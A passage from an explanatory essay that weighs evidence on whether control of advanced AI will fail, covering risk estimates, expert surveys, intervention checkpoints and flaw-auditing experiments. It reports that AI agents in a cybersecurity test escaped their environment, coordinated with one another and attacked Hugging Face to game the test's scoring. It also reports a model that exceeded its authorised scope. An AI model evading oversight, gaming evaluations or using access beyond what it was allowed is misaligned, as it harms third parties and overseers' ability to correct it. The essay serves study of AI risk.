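The total is the sum of the six routes. A computer calculates it 1,000 times, each time drawing every input at random from a range of plausible values, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

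The ranges come from experts' published opinions and mostly lie between 5% and 30% for the threats and between 30% and 80% for the failure of a barrier. The total is about 1% if every input is at the bottom of its typical range and about 96% if every input is at the top.

The interval is narrow because the simulation draws each input separately, so a low value for one usually offsets a high value for another. Real mistakes are less likely to offset each other. If experts underestimate how hard alignment is, they will be too optimistic about several barriers at once. In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, moving the probabilities of all six threats together to the ends of their ranges gives 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the 90% interval.

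The model also treats the barriers as independent, which leaves out any weakness that would defeat several at once. Yet it lists one barrier, alignment techniques that work on very capable systems, against three of the six threats. The result agrees with surveys of experts, but such surveys were among its sources, so the agreement is not an independent check. The 12.8% is best read as another summary of expert opinion.

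### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. The agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scoring them so that they could outwit it.

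The OpenAI researchers who ran the test didn't know about the breach while it was happening. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

This was a full control failure, because the agents acted against their overseers' intentions and nobody stopped them before they had broken into another company. It makes Bostrom's doubts about confinement more plausible, along with the idea that a system can do serious harm without a hostile goal, since the agents apparently did this to get a good score on a test.

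The agents were in contact with one another, though, so the attack is closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones, and 700 out of 1,200 shouldn't be read as the rate at which AI agents misbehave. OpenAI was also testing their ability to hack, which made an attack more likely than it would be from an agent that books flights. To estimate the failure rate, we would need to know how many comparable tests ended without trouble.

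According to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an argument for existential catastrophe also has to show that a hazard has real effects, the effects spread on a large scale, people fail to intervene, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. Each transition needs its own evidence. The July attack had real effects on another company but fell far short of a catastrophe for civilisation. Sceptics especially doubt the later transitions. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a deadly virus is like building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. His objection concerns what an uncontrolled AI could do, so it weakens the third step of the argument but not the second.

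Optimists and pessimists can agree on every detail of the attack and still draw very different conclusions from it, because they may disagree about how likely such an accident would be if control were going to work. Suppose someone has a 30% credence that control of far more capable systems will fail, and thinks an incident like this was 90% likely if so. If it was also 60% likely if control will hold, because engineers usually have accidents while they learn, the credence should rise to 39%. If it was only 10% likely in that case, the credence should rise to 79%.

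It is only mildly reassuring that people contained it. The agents probably couldn't have caused an existential catastrophe whatever they had tried, so we would expect people to have contained it whether or not control will fail later.

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Pessimists can point out that the problem persisted two months after the attack, in a newer model from the same company. But the tests caught it, and OpenAI held the model back as a result. Carlsmith's third premise requires misaligned systems that still look attractive to deploy, and OpenAI evidently didn't find this one attractive enough. The episode is weaker evidence about whether tests would catch a system planning a treacherous turn.

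Most of the surveys predate these events. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes one exception, a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and about 8% found it not plausible at all. The sample is small, and saying that a major risk is plausible is a much weaker claim than saying that control will probably fail. Nearly half of the same researchers expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good.

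### Signs that control may hold

In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" for its model Claude Opus 5.5. A developer knows its own model better than outsiders do and can run tests that they can't. It also profits from the release that a low rating helps to justify. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, acknowledged the general problem in a series of interviews with current and former AI company staff: as SMARTmania reports, she encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. (She was talking about the suspicion that warnings of doom are a form of marketing, so the conflict of interest can distort estimates in either direction.)

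Even a completely honest rating would cover only one model, with its current abilities and safeguards. Someone can consistently accept that Claude Opus 5.5 is low-risk and still expect control to fail with a system ten years more advanced. The rating does count against the view that every capable AI already behaves dangerously whenever it gets the chance.

In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, automated researchers, which are AI systems that do research themselves, mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom depends on the assumption that the alignment field will make very little progress in time. If AI systems can do a growing share of alignment work, progress might speed up just as the systems become dangerous.

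Ten successes out of ten is a good result but a small sample. A method that works on only three quarters of problems would still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time. More importantly, somebody had to identify the ten failures before any human or machine could work on them. Researchers can tell whether they have reduced a failure they know how to measure, but pessimists worry most about failures that a system conceals, which can't be targeted until somebody finds them. It is also unclear who would check the work of an automated researcher that is itself misaligned.

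### How many chances people will have to intervene

A common reason for optimism is that a dangerous superintelligence couldn't arrive without people's help. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". Its premises are roughly these:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down.
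2. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. The psychologist Steven Pinker puts it most briefly when he says that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In another version, an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips, much as people need plants to supply oxygen, so it would have reason to keep people alive.

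Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. They say it could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to turn it off. They infer most of this from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The inference is reasonable for such a system, but it applies less to earlier systems, which might be dangerous while still depending on a data centre that people can turn off.

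They find the decision whether to build it more promising, but that requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate. New abilities have sometimes appeared in AI models without warning, and tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading developer joined. Developers' attitudes have since shifted somewhat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Irving thinks this falls short because the companies could stop on their own, as SMARTmania notes.

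The argument also proves less than its supporters need. Its conclusion is only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, which is a good answer to someone who thinks control is impossible. Someone who thinks control will probably fail can accept that conclusion, because people often don't do what they are able to do.

Whether the checkpoints make failure unlikely depends on how likely people are to use them. Five checkpoints that each have an independent 50% chance of stopping the danger would all fail only 3% of the time. But people are unlikely to use any of them unless they recognise that something is wrong. If there is a 60% chance that they recognise it, and the checkpoints work as before when they do and not at all when they don't, the chance of failure is 42%. Adding more checkpoints would hardly reduce that figure, because most of it comes from the 40% chance that nobody sees the problem.

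### From today's systems to much stronger ones

All the direct evidence concerns systems much weaker than the ones in the argument. To see what might change, it helps to split a control failure into its two parts:

P(control fails) = P(unintended behaviour) × P(no correction in time, given unintended behaviour)

For an existential catastrophe, "in time" means before the damage becomes permanent. More capable systems could behave in unintended ways less often and still be harder to correct when they do. The figures in this table are invented.

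| System | Chance of unintended behaviour | Chance that people don't correct it in time | Chance that control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Much stronger, pessimistic case | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Much stronger, optimistic case | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

The public would see fewer incidents in both of the later cases than it does now, but in the pessimistic case the risk would have risen fifteenfold. A fall in incidents is therefore poor evidence of safety unless people also know how well they would cope with those that remain.

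Contained failures in weak systems don't have to lead to uncontained failures in strong ones. Some current misbehaviour may come from misunderstanding what people want, and a more capable system could understand its instructions better. Accidents also give companies strong reason to improve their safeguards. A company whose agents have escaped from a test environment can build a more secure one before its systems can do anything irreversible.

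Success with weak systems may not carry over to stronger ones either. Supervisors can check an AI's work while they understand it, but when a system does research beyond their ability, they may have to take its results on trust. A safeguard might also work now only because no system has yet been clever enough to look for its weak point. On the first critical try, there would be no chance to discover this and repair the safeguard.

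The claim that AI is advancing faster than the means of controlling it does not settle whether control will probably fail. Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between the two the capability–control gap and warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. Nobody has a common scale for measuring both. Existing safeguards may keep an adequate margin even if the gap is growing, and a gap that stays the same may already be too wide.

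Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complains that predictions of doom can't be tested. "Scientific claims require falsifiability," she told Scripps News. Nobody can test a prediction about human extinction in advance, but researchers can study the two factors in the formula separately in existing systems. One team could plant a hidden flaw in a model and ask another team to find it without telling them what it is. Repeating this with each new generation would show whether flaws get harder to detect as models become more capable. If auditors found 90% of the flaws in one generation, 70% in the next and 40% in the one after that, pessimists would have better evidence than any survey can provide. If the rate stayed at 90%, they would have to explain why they expect it to fall sharply later. They might answer that a planted flaw could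 be easier to find than one that a system has reason to hide.
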